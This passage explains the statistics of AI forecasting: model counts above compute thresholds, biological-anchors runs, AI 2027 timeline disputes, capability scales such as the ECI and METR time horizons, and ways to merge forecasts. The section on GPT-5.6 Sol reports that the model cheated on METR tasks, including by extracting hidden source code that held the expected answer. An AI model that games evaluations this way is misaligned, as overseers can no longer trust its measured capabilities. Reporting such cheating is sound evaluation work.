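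Epoch AI then adjusted the requirement because it considers the method's estimates close to an upper bound. It multiplied each requirement's distance from 1e25 FLOP, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, so 1e32 FLOP became 1e30. This adjustment preserves order, so each percentile of the new distribution is the adjusted value of the same percentile in the old one.

The simulation's output is sensitive to growth in spending. In October 2023, Epoch AI raised its 80% interval for that growth from 34–91% a year to 146–246%. The published specification still uses a normal distribution centred on 62.7%, which matches the old interval. Anyone who rebuilt the model from that specification would get slower compute growth than Epoch AI's stated inputs imply.

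### Counting models above a threshold

Regulators also want to know how many models will exceed a given amount of compute. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 1e25 FLOP, and the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework used 1e26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. The median is 165 for the first threshold, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306, and 81 for the second, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148.

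The forecasters started with the total compute available for AI and assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They drew the largest run's share of this training compute at random, divided the compute among models of different sizes according to past patterns, and filled each size band with models until its compute ran out. They repeated this 1,000 times and took the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the counts. The median count of 165 therefore comes from the full set of simulations, not from a single calculation with middle inputs.

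Some of the inputs depend on a choice of scale. One source implied that AI compute grows 3.4-fold a year and another implied 6.3-fold. Kumar and Manning averaged the two, giving the lower figure three times the weight, and got 4.1. Averaging on the log scale with the same weights would have given 4.0, which makes total growth over four years 14% lower. The choice of scale mattered more for the largest run's share. When they tested the model on past years, they drew this share from a uniform distribution between 5% and 50%, so its median was 27.5%. For 2025 to 2028 they used a lognormal distribution over roughly the same range, which lowers the median to 16%. They changed the distribution because they expected more companies to train models at the frontier, but this means that the test used different settings from the forecast.

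The test was also easier than it looks, because Kumar and Manning fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which included the 2020 to 2023 counts they tested it on. All of those counts fell inside the model's 90% intervals, which they consider strong evidence for the forecast.

Subtracting published percentiles can be misleading. Kumar and Manning note that the 95th percentile for models above 1e25 FLOP rises by 37 in 2025 and by 55, 82 and 105 in the next three years. The 105 isn't the 95th percentile of new models in 2028, because the simulations with the highest totals in 2027 needn't be the ones that add the most models in 2028. For the same reason, the median number of models between 1e25 and 1e26 FLOP needn't be 165 minus 81.

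Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used the same database but a different forecasting model, which projects the largest training run first and then places other AI models relative to it. Its median forecast is about 10 AI models above 1e26 FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and 80 by 2028. If "by 2028" also means the start of the year, the comparable forecast from Kumar and Manning is 47, with an interval of 27 to 81. Epoch AI's median is therefore almost at Kumar and Manning's 95th percentile. Each team's interval covers uncertainty about the inputs to its own forecasting model, but not the possibility that the other team's model is better.

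Epoch AI also kept its scenarios separate from its intervals. Its conservative and aggressive scenarios set investment, the total number of models and the number near the frontier to plausible extremes together. The conservative scenario gives 61 models above 1e26 FLOP by 2030 and the aggressive one gives 528, compared with 235 in the median scenario. Within each scenario, Epoch AI varied three other inputs at random and reported an 80% interval, but it attached no probability to the scenarios themselves.

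Reasonable middle values can combine into an implausible result. When Epoch AI added up the electricity needed for all the training runs in its first draft, the total for 2030 was too high in both the median and the aggressive scenario. Epoch AI so cut the median investment in the largest run's hardware from about $300 billion to $200 billion, and the aggressive figure from $2 trillion to $1 trillion. The aggressive scenario still needs about 700 gigawatts, while projections of total AI power demand centre on about 100. Epoch AI calls this plausible but unlikely.

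### Tournament forecasts in the biological-anchors model

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy published a model of when the compute needed to train transformative AI would become attainable. She estimated how much compute that would take using "biological anchors", such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime, and combined the estimate with forecasts of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about similar inputs in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, though only 31 or 32 of them answered each relevant question.

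In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar (2023) put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model but kept the model's original distribution for the compute requirement. The "median" run used the group's median answer to each question. The "aggressive" run used the 5th percentile for hardware costs and the 95th for spending and algorithmic progress, and the "conservative" run reversed these percentiles.

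| Inputs | Chance of enough compute by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's (2020) | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 (her overall forecast) |
| Superforecasters, aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | About 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | About 2090 |
| Superforecasters, conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

Hadshar suggests that readers can treat the two extreme runs as a 90% interval for the median estimate. That would be right if the three inputs were perfectly correlated. If they were independent, lognormal and equally important, the interval would cover about 99.6%. Growth in spending mattered most, which brings the figure closer to 90%, but nobody asked the forecasters how the inputs were related, so the coverage is unknown.

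The extreme runs change three inputs and keep Cotra's uncertainty about the compute requirement. They give a range for the median arrival year, "between 2065 and some time after 2100". The range for the arrival date itself is much wider. Even the median run, with a median year of about 2090, gives a 3% chance of enough compute by 2030.

Hadshar inferred growth rates from forecasts for two dates, using the same percentile for both. But spending grows fastest if it starts low and ends high, so the growth between two 95th percentiles isn't the 95th percentile of growth. This may be one reason the resulting range was so narrow. When Hadshar repeated the exercise with the Direct Approach model, the superforecasters' range for spending growth was 6.4% to 11% a year, compared with Epoch AI's 34% to 91% at the time. The median arrival year was 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs, 2052 with the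 tournament experts' and 2036 with Epoch AI's.

None of these dates is what the superforecasters believed. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, while Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35%. The survey defined transformative AI by economic growth and the model defines it by available compute, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Hadshar also thinks the forecasters probably wouldn't accept the model's assumptions. The runs are best used to see how much of the disagreement with Cotra comes from these three inputs.

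### How the compute forecasts have fared

Some of the tournament's inputs were wrong within a year. The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch AI estimated that the largest run of 2023 cost $61 million. Hadshar found that the price of compute in 2023 was already outside the superforecasters' 90% interval, and that Cotra's price forecast was also inaccurate, but less so.

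The longer-term spending forecast looks worse. The superforecasters' medians imply that spending doubles every 8.4 years, so the largest run would cost about $300 million in 2050. In May 2025, Epoch AI said that computing clusters costing on the order of $10 billion were already under construction. This hardware can serve several runs, but if even a tenth of its cost counted towards one run, that run would cost about three times the forecast for 2050. Cotra had forecast a $1 billion run by 2025. She later thought this less likely, but her figure appears much closer.

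The forecasts of model counts are too recent for a firm verdict. In April 2025, when Kumar and Manning published theirs, about 30 publicly available models were above 1e25 FLOP and two were above 1e26. Their 90% intervals for the end of 2026 are 51 to 119 models above 1e25 FLOP and 12 to 38 above 1e26. A low count at that date wouldn't be conclusive, because models enter the database some months after their release. Frontier developers have also tended to publish fewer details of their training, so many of the compute figures available to outsiders in 2026 are likely to be estimates. Information is limited even for smaller models. Of at least 324 models above 1e23 FLOP in May 2025, only 84 counted as notable and had a specific compute estimate.

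### The arrival date with median parameters

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, distinguishes two dates that people easily confuse. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* defines the median arrival date as the median of the whole forecast, and the "arrival date with median parameters" as the date the model gives when every parameter is set to its median. The group warns that the two sometimes differ significantly. Some newspapers compared one kind of date with the other.

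A forecast made from median inputs can differ greatly from the median forecast when a milestone has several requirements. Suppose an AI system needs both enough compute and a new training method, and each independently has a 50% chance of being available by 2030. With both dates at their medians, the system arrives in 2030. But the chance that both are ready by then is 25%, so the median arrival date is later. If either one were enough, the chance would be 75% and the median would be earlier.

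Using median parameters made little difference to the date forecast by AI Futures Project's original model, the group reports in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The model forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The blogger titotal had used median parameters to analyse the model.

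The reply explains why. If time horizons grow exponentially, the time required is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed. The doubling time is lognormal, and the number of doublings is normal because it is the logarithm of a lognormal quantity. When the number of doublings is almost always positive, its distribution has a longer lower tail on the log scale, which pulls the median of the product slightly below the product of the medians. If the standard deviation of the number of doublings is 10% of its mean, the shift is at most about half a percent.

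This calculation assumes a fixed shape for the growth curve, but the shape was uncertain too. The group gave 45% weight to faster-than-exponential growth and 10% to slower-than-exponential growth. The median of the simulations reflects all the possible shapes, while a run with median parameters has to use one.

A mistake about a middle value had a larger effect. In the model, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research rises from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. The code interpolated between these factors on the log scale, so the halfway value was their geometric mean, 3.06. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had intended to subtract 1 first, interpolate between 0.1 and 7.5, and then add the 1 back, which gives a halfway factor of 1.87. Correcting this made the median arrival date nine months later. Together with the other corrections, it moved the median for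 this version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

### Matching the mean and moving the median

Another dispute about the same project concerned the distribution of one input. In a second version of the model, the doubling time of AI time horizons changed once AI systems had mastered RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The new doubling time had a lognormal distribution, with a 10th percentile of 0.5 months and a 90th percentile of 18 months. Peter Johnson objected that this gave too much probability to extremely short doubling times. He compared it with an inverse Gaussian distribution that had the same mean and variance. An inverse Gaussian describes how long a process with steady growth and random fluctuations takes to reach a given level.

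Johnson's parameters for the matched distribution, a mean of 7.97 and a shape parameter of 1.315, are correct. Calculating the other summaries shows how much the match leaves open:

| Doubling time, in months | Lognormal | Matched inverse Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Standard deviation | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| Median | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Mode | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 10th percentile | 0.50 | 0.44 |
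| 90th percentile | 18 | 18.7 |
| Chance of less than 1 month | 22% | 29% |
| Chance of less than 0.1 months | 0.7% | 0.03% |

Johnson is right about the extremes, since a doubling time of under three days is about 20 times as likely under the lognormal as under its replacement. But the replacement lowers the median doubling time by 30% and makes a doubling time of under a month more likely. Swapping the distributions while keeping the mean and variance would therefore not make progress generally slower in the model.

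Johnson acknowledged that this swap did not solve the problem. He objected more broadly that the fast timelines came from the uncertainty itself, not from any estimate of the growth rate. He pointed out that the model treats progress as speeding up after RE-Bench, though only the median doubling time gets shorter and the mean gets longer. The 10th percentile falls to a fifth of its earlier value. Reducing the spread while keeping the mean the same would lengthen the median. If the shape parameter were ten times as large, the mean doubling time would still be 8 months, but the median would be about 6.2 months, twice the lognormal's.

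One of the forecasters first replied that the two kinds of distribution looked very similar when plotted. Johnson later agreed that his concern applied only to the doubling time after RE-Bench, not to the earlier one. The AI Futures Project paid him $500 for his criticisms of the model as a whole. It conceded to titotal that it had not handled the change in doubling time ideally, but said that keeping the doubling time the same would have made little difference to the results. According to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), a first round of changes after feedback lengthened Lifland's timelines "noticeably but not greatly". The group replaced the whole model in December 2025 and dropped the RE-Bench component.

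## What can be said of capability levels when the scale itself is a choice?

A forecaster can say which of two models will be more capable, and how likely a model is to pass a named test, without choosing a scale of capability. She must choose one before she can give an average capability or call one model twice as capable as another. Training compute doesn't raise this problem because it has a standard unit, FLOP. Capability has several rival measures, such as benchmark scores, index points and hours of human work, and nobody has shown that any of them is its natural scale.

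### Three types of scale

An ordinal scale gives only the order of things. Finishing places in a race show who was faster but not by how much. An interval scale also has steps of equal size, so a rise from 20 to 30°C is the same as a rise from 30 to 40°C. But its zero is arbitrary, so 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so 2e26 FLOP is twice 1e26 FLOP.

The types differ in how freely you can relabel the scale without changing what it tells you:

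| Type | Example | Harmless relabelling | Statements it supports, in addition to those in the rows above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Finishing places | Any that keeps the order | Rankings, medians, other percentiles, exceedance probabilities |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | x becomes mx + c, with m positive | Means, standard deviations, comparisons between gaps |
| Ratio | FLOP, hours | x becomes mx, with m positive | "Twice as much", geometric means, orders of magnitude |

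Even the statement that a forecast spans three orders of magnitude therefore needs a ratio scale.

### From benchmark scores to index points

Raw benchmark scores are a poor scale of capability. A model that scores 20% has answered twice as many questions correctly as one that scores 10%, but the additional questions may be much harder or much easier than the first 10%. Scores also cannot exceed 100%, however capable the model is.

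Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The statistical model is the one that Ho and colleagues used to place AI models on a single scale:

score = s(a(C − D)), where s(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function s is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped and turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. If a is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The score is 73% if capability is one unit higher, 88% if it is two units higher, and 27% if it is one unit lower.

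Epoch AI knows the scores and estimates a, C and D by finding the values that best reproduce all the scores at once. Two models need not have been tested on the same benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks each was tested on.

The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or its unit. Adding 10 to every C and every D changes no prediction, because C − D stays the same. Nor does doubling every C and D while halving every a. Epoch AI fixes the zero point and unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. In an earlier version, GPT-5 was at 2.7. An interval scale allows exactly these changes, shifting and rescaling, so the ECI is an interval scale if the logistic curve is the right one.

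### From task lengths to hours

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the time horizon because they thought the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. The equation behind it, which METR (2026) set out in March, is nearly the same as the ECI's:

chance of success = s(β(log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes a skilled human, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is a slope. The logarithm of h corresponds to C, and the logarithm of t to D. METR measures a task's difficulty by timing people, whereas Epoch AI infers it from the scores. The slope is specific to the AI model in METR's equation and to the benchmark in Epoch AI's.

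The equation also gives the odds of success as (h/t)^β. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's estimates were about 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%, which makes β about 0.6. Doubling the length of a task then cuts the odds by a third. The model's predicted success rate is 60% on six-hour tasks, 50% on 12-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks.

The hours also depend on how METR averages people's times. When several people complete a task, it takes the geometric mean. METR (2026) estimated in January that using the arithmetic mean instead would raise these averages by about 25%. The timings are also noisy, since 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's estimated true length.

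Epoch AI publishes C, while METR publishes h, the time horizon, which is the exponential of the quantity that corresponds to C. The same progress can therefore look like a straight line on one chart and an exponential curve on the other. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which at 5 points per doubling implies that the time horizon doubles about every 130 days. METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. The match is partly luck, because the two estimates cover different periods.

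### The argument that capability has "no good y-axis"

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that neither chart measures how much better AI models are getting, because capability has "no good y-axis". He accepts that benchmarks usually put models in the right order, but argues that the sizes of the gaps between them come from the assumed curve.

The logistic curve treats the step from 50% to 73% as equal to the step from 73% to 88%. If scores rose in a straight line from 0 to 100%, the second step would be only about two-thirds as large as the first. Ho and colleagues tried such a line, and it fitted the benchmark scores as well as the logistic curve, with an R² (the share of variation that a model explains) of 0.868 against 0.864. We therefore can't tell from the data which spacing is right.

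The ECI also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, you could apply any increasing function, such as the exponential or the cube, to every C and D, redraw the curves to match, and predict the same scores. The scores would then determine only the order of capability levels.

Lewis thinks even the right curve would not settle the matter, because a perfect scale for answering benchmark questions may not be a scale of capability. The best chess programs would never lose to a human. On a scale of winning odds, they are infinitely better than people, but few players would say they are infinitely better at chess.

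Lewis then considers capability measured in hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, this 426-minute gain would be a larger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a log scale, it is 1.3 doublings. Opus 4.5 was already 12 to 15 doublings ahead of GPT-2, whose horizon METR puts at roughly 0.5 to 3 seconds. Lewis also finds that each doubling corresponds to about 6 percentage points on METR's task suite, so the update adds about 8 points.

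Lewis thinks the exponential trend may come from people more than from AI. If human completion times grow exponentially as tasks get harder, steady gains in AI ability will look exponential when measured in hours. Research on human response times also suggests this, since those times are roughly lognormal. A task's length would then be defined only for a given person. METR's engineers, for instance, were about ten times as fast as outside contractors on tasks from METR's own codebase.

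Lewis also doubts that the two charts confirm each other. Both show progress speeding up in 2024, but a change in the tests could have produced both accelerations. Benchmarks released since the start of that year are on average about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and many test the multi-step reasoning that the newest models had been trained to do. METR's suite joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones, and the speed-up begins near the join. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the same pattern would appear if progress really did speed up and the equations correctly accounted for the steeper tests.

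### In defence of index points and hours

Epoch AI says the ECI is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. It doesn't claim that other quantities are linear in the index, and gives time horizon as an example of one that isn't. It also calls the index's absolute values and slopes meaningless, but says a change in slope shows that progress has sped up or slowed down.

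On any given benchmark, equal steps on the index multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. The claim that equal steps are equally impressive is harder to defend. In Ho and colleagues' version, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was possibly twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, though many people had found the earlier improvement more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that frequent releases had made the later gain less noticeable, or that data on the early models were too sparse.

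Lewis concedes that the choice of curve makes little difference overall, since most plausible curves are close to straight in the middle. He also accepts that capability is nearer to linear in the ECI than in the ECI raised to the power 250. People can often rank gaps as well as levels, even without a unit. He still thinks this falls well short of what a claim about rates of progress needs. But it does give the forecaster something between an ordinal and an interval scale. She can trust that a 20-point gap is larger than a 2-point one, but not that it is ten times as large.

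A defender of measuring in hours can reply that hours are a real quantity, whatever capability is. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so doubling the length of the tasks a model can do doubles something people care about. On this view, the comparison between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 no longer seems absurd. A training run 2.5 times the size of the previous record also adds more FLOP than the record itself used, and nobody objects to that comparison, because the scale measures FLOP.

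But the hours apply to a particular set of tasks. In its January list of caveats, METR says that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work AI can automate, partly because the remaining failures may take people longer to fix.

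If a different set of tasks only multiplied every horizon by a constant, the number of doublings would stay the same. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the multiplier isn't constant. He reports that in OpenAI's real work, the horizon at 80% success was far shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart implied, and that it grew much more slowly between June and October. If that holds up, even the growth rate depends on the choice of tasks.

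METR has been changing its tasks too. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The same model will get a shorter time horizon from a suite that gives such tasks more weight.

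In its January post, METR defends the narrower claim that errors in individual estimates hardly affect the trend, because horizons range over several orders of magnitude. That trend is what METR set out to measure in the original paper. The errors for single models are large. METR's first interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a range that includes its later estimate for Opus 4.6.

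### What a forecaster can still say

Suppose one company's next model will certainly have a time horizon of 4 hours, while a rival's is equally likely to have one of 1 hour or 10 hours. The rival has the higher mean in hours, 5.5 against 4. But on an index that adds 5 points for each doubling of the time horizon, the first company has the higher mean, because its model is 10 points above a 1-hour model and the rival's is on average 8.3 points above it. Which company's model will be more capable on average therefore depends on the scale chosen.

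Other questions have the same answer on both scales. The rival has a 50% chance of producing the better model and a 50% chance of passing 8 hours, or the equivalent number of index points. Percentiles also convert from one scale to the other.

Like the mean, "twice as capable" depends on the choice of scale. A model that improves from 4 hours to 8 has doubled on the hours scale, but if it started at 150 on the index, the same improvement is a gain of about 3%. That percentage would change if Epoch AI picked different anchors for the index.

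Claims about acceleration need an interval scale, because they compare one rate of progress with another. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on the company's own benchmark index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval does not include uncertainty about how the index should be spaced, and the ratio could be very different on another scale. For example, a time horizon that doubles every four months grows at a constant rate in doublings, but each year it gains eight times as many hours as the year before. METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement.

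The chance of passing a milestone means the same thing on every scale, but a forecaster who estimates it by extending a trend still has to choose a scale. METR treats a time horizon of 167 hours as a month of work. That level is 22 updates away if every future update adds 426 minutes, as Opus 4.6 did, but only three away if every update adds 1.3 doublings. Past data can help with this choice, even though they can't show what capability is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line did.

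The order of models isn't fully reliable either. In METR's March analysis, changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. The better results made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. A model that does better on some tasks and no worse on any other can therefore rank lower. Rankings also differ between domains, so a milestone should name the test and the success rate it requires, as in "a 50% time horizon of 167 hours on METR's suite". People can't check whether a model has reached "human-level capability", because that phrase specifies neither.

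### When a mean of hours is the right summary

Someone who wants to add up the hours of work that AI will do, or multiply them by a wage, needs the mean number of hours, just as an insurer needs the mean loss. A mean time horizon doesn't provide this, because a time horizon is a level of difficulty, not an amount of work.

Imagine a company with 100 two-hour tasks and 20 twenty-hour tasks, 600 hours of work in all. An AI model attempts each task once, and its success follows METR's equation with β at 0.6. With a horizon of 4 hours, the model completes 231 hours of this work on average. With a horizon of 400 hours, it completes 535. If the planner thinks these horizons equally likely, she should expect 383 hours. Putting the mean horizon of 202 hours into the equation would give her 508, which is a third too high, and the geometric mean of 40 hours would give her 413. She has to convert each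 possible horizon into hours of work first and take the average afterwards. (The example ignores the time people spend checking the results and repairing failures, which would reduce the saving.)

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the missing midpoint

METR's June estimate of 71 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheating attempts discarded, shows how little the ends of an interval can reveal about the estimate between them. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The other two ways of treating such attempts gave very different results:

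| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR's estimate of 71 hours is far below the midpoint of its 95% interval, 13 to 11,400 hours, whether that midpoint is arithmetic (about 5,700 hours) or geometric (about 385). A reader who saw only the interval might therefore guess a much higher figure. A lognormal with the same interval would have a median of 385 hours and a mean of about 1,700, whereas METR's estimate is only a quarter of the way up the interval on the log scale. With the standard method, the geometric midpoint is closer to the estimate, at 14 hours compared with 11.3.

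The interval is so lopsided because METR had almost no data to limit the horizon from above. Its suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and discarding the cheating attempts left several informative long tasks with no data. Any horizon beyond 30 hours is extrapolated from the fitted curve and depends on the curve's slope, β. If a model completes 60% of 30-hour tasks, the curve reaches 50% at 59 hours when β is 0.6 and at 1,730 hours when β is 0.1. A bootstrap redraw with a shallow curve can therefore produce a horizon of thousands of hours. The interval's upper end, 11,400 hours, is nearly six years of full-time work.

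METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and it considers its task suite unreliable above 16 hours. Moving from the strictest treatment of cheating to the most lenient adds at least 4.6 doublings to the estimate, or more than a year and a half of progress at a doubling every 131 days. Anyone writing a forecasting question about whether a model will pass 50 hours would need to specify how cheating is treated, because the point estimate is below 50 hours under METR's standard method and above it under the other two.

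METR could still reach a conclusion about thresholds. It used other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, along with the long-term trend, to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research.

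## How should the answers of many forecasters be merged?

Anyone merging forecasts has to choose a scale, such as linear or logarithmic, even if every forecaster has explained exactly what their number means. Suppose two people forecast the size of a company's next training run, one at 1e26 FLOP and the other at 1e30. The arithmetic mean is 5e29 FLOP, and it would hardly change if the lower forecast were 1e20. The geometric mean is 1e28 FLOP, a factor of 100 from each forecast.

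The median of an even number of answers depends on the scale, because it is the midpoint of the two middle answers. If two forecasters answer 1e26 and 1e30 FLOP, the median is 5e29 on the FLOP scale and 1e28 on the log scale. If a third answers 1e27, the median becomes 1e27 on every scale, because an odd number of answers has a single middle one. The arithmetic and geometric means are still far apart, at 3.3e29 and 4.6e27.

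### Averaging probabilities or percentiles

Now give each of the first two forecasters a lognormal distribution with a spread of half an order of magnitude. There are two common ways to merge them:

- To average probabilities, pick a value, take the chance each forecaster gives to an outcome at or below it, and average the chances. Repeat this for every value.
- To average percentiles, pick a percentile, take each forecaster's value at that percentile, and average the values. Repeat this for every percentile.

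*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) calls these vertical and horizontal averaging, after their directions on a graph of cumulative probability.

Averaging the forecasters' probabilities gives the same result on every scale. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that the merged probability of an outcome depends only on the probabilities the forecasters gave to that outcome, and changing the scale doesn't change those. Averaging percentiles gives a result that depends on the scale, because at each percentile the organiser is averaging two FLOP figures, as with the two point forecasts.

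| Method | Merged 90% interval (FLOP) | Chance of more than 1e29 FLOP | Mean (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probabilities, on any scale | 2.3e25 to 4.4e30 | 49% | 9.7e29 |
| Average percentiles on the log scale | 1.5e27 to 6.6e28 | 2% | 1.9e28 |
| Average percentiles on the FLOP scale | 7.5e28 to 3.3e30 | 92% | 9.7e29 |

The two intervals from averaged percentiles don't overlap. The log-scale interval is also odd because each forecaster gives less than a 1% chance that the outcome falls inside it.

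### What happens to disagreement

Averaging two forecasters' probabilities preserves their disagreement. If one forecast is centred near 1e26 and the other near 1e30, the merged distribution has a hump near each, and only about 2% of its probability lies within a factor of ten of its median, 1e28. Averaging their percentiles on the log scale instead gives a single hump at 1e28, as if both forecasters had measured the same thing and their errors had cancelled.

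*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) gives the algebra for the variance of the merged forecast. When you average probabilities, the merged variance is the average of the forecasters' variances plus the variance of their means. On the log scale, that is 0.25 + 4 = 4.25 here, so the standard deviation is 2.1 orders of magnitude. When you average percentiles, the merged variance doesn't depend on the forecasters' means, so the standard deviation is half an order of magnitude whether the two forecasters are a factor of 10,000 apart or agree completely.

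A third method, the logarithmic pool, takes the geometric mean of the forecasters' probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to add up to 1. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, one forecaster gives three outcomes probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. The logarithmic pool is 75%, 15% and 10%, while the plain averages are 67.5%, 20.5% and 12%. The second outcome falls furthest below its plain average because one forecaster gave it only 5%, and a low probability pulls a geometric mean down more than a plain average.

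The logarithmic pool also gives the same forecast on any scale when the quantity is continuous, because the change-of-variables factor is the same for every forecaster. But for the two training-run forecasts, it gives the narrow interval from 1.5e27 to 6.6e28. Each forecaster practically rules out the values that the other expects, so nearly all the probability ends up in the middle, which both consider very unlikely. Scale independence therefore doesn't guarantee a forecast that anyone in the group would accept.

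### Which method performs better

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, made the best-known case for averaging percentiles. They proved that averaging percentiles always gives a narrower forecast than averaging probabilities, but the same mean if both are done on the same scale. The table's two FLOP means, both 9.7e29, are an example. They also found that averaging percentiles did better on economists' forecasts of growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

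Averaging forecasters' probabilities can produce a distribution that is too wide, even if every forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that their 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time. Each forecaster's interval already allows for their own errors, and the merged distribution adds the disagreement between forecasters. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, reports a study by Busetti in which averaging percentiles worked better than both averaging probabilities and the logarithmic pool when the individual forecasts had large biases.

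Cooke's own test, however, favoured averaging probabilities over averaging percentiles. He used 49 studies in which 530 experts had given percentiles for 580 quantities with known true values, and checked how often the true values fell between the merged percentiles. At the 5% significance level, he would reject the averaged percentiles as statistically inaccurate in 28 studies and the averaged probabilities in only 2. At the 0.1% level, the counts were 15 and 1.

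Averaged percentiles were about twice as informative as averaged probabilities on Cooke's measure, which rewards narrow forecasts, and they were more accurate in 11 of the 49 studies. Cooke multiplies accuracy by informativeness to get a combined score, and the two methods have nearly the same average score, 0.14 for percentiles and 0.15 for probabilities. The main difference is that averaged percentiles failed much more often and much more badly.

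The most likely reason for the conflict is that the forecasters differed. Economists who predict next year's inflation see the same data and rarely disagree by much. In Cooke's studies, only 26% of the individual experts passed the 5% test, so most were probably overconfident, and averaging probabilities helped by widening their forecasts. Long-range AI forecasts look more like those in Cooke's studies. Forecasters disagree by orders of magnitude, and the superforecasters whose answers Hadshar put into the biological-anchors model gave a 90% interval for the price of compute that was wrong within a year. This favours averaging probabilities, though neither case involved forecasts that reach decades ahead.

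Some methods compromise between vertical and horizontal averaging. *Angular Combining* proposes averaging along a slanted line, whose angle the organiser must also choose. *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022), which merges the forecasts of neural networks, averages percentiles but allows weights that don't add up to 1, so the organiser can stretch the merged forecast. Choosing the right amount of stretch requires a record of past outcomes, which most AI forecasts don't have.

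An organiser can also take the median, rather than the average, of the forecasters' values at each percentile. With an odd number of forecasters, this gives the same result on the original scale as on a logarithmic one, and the same result as taking the median of their probabilities at each value.

### The Samotsvety dates

In January 2023, eight members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) estimated the years by which artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined by a demanding version of the Turing test, would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Their 50% years ran from 2034 to 2060. Samotsvety published arithmetic and geometric means of these years, and both were 2041. For the 90% years, the arithmetic mean was 2164 and the geometric mean was 2163.

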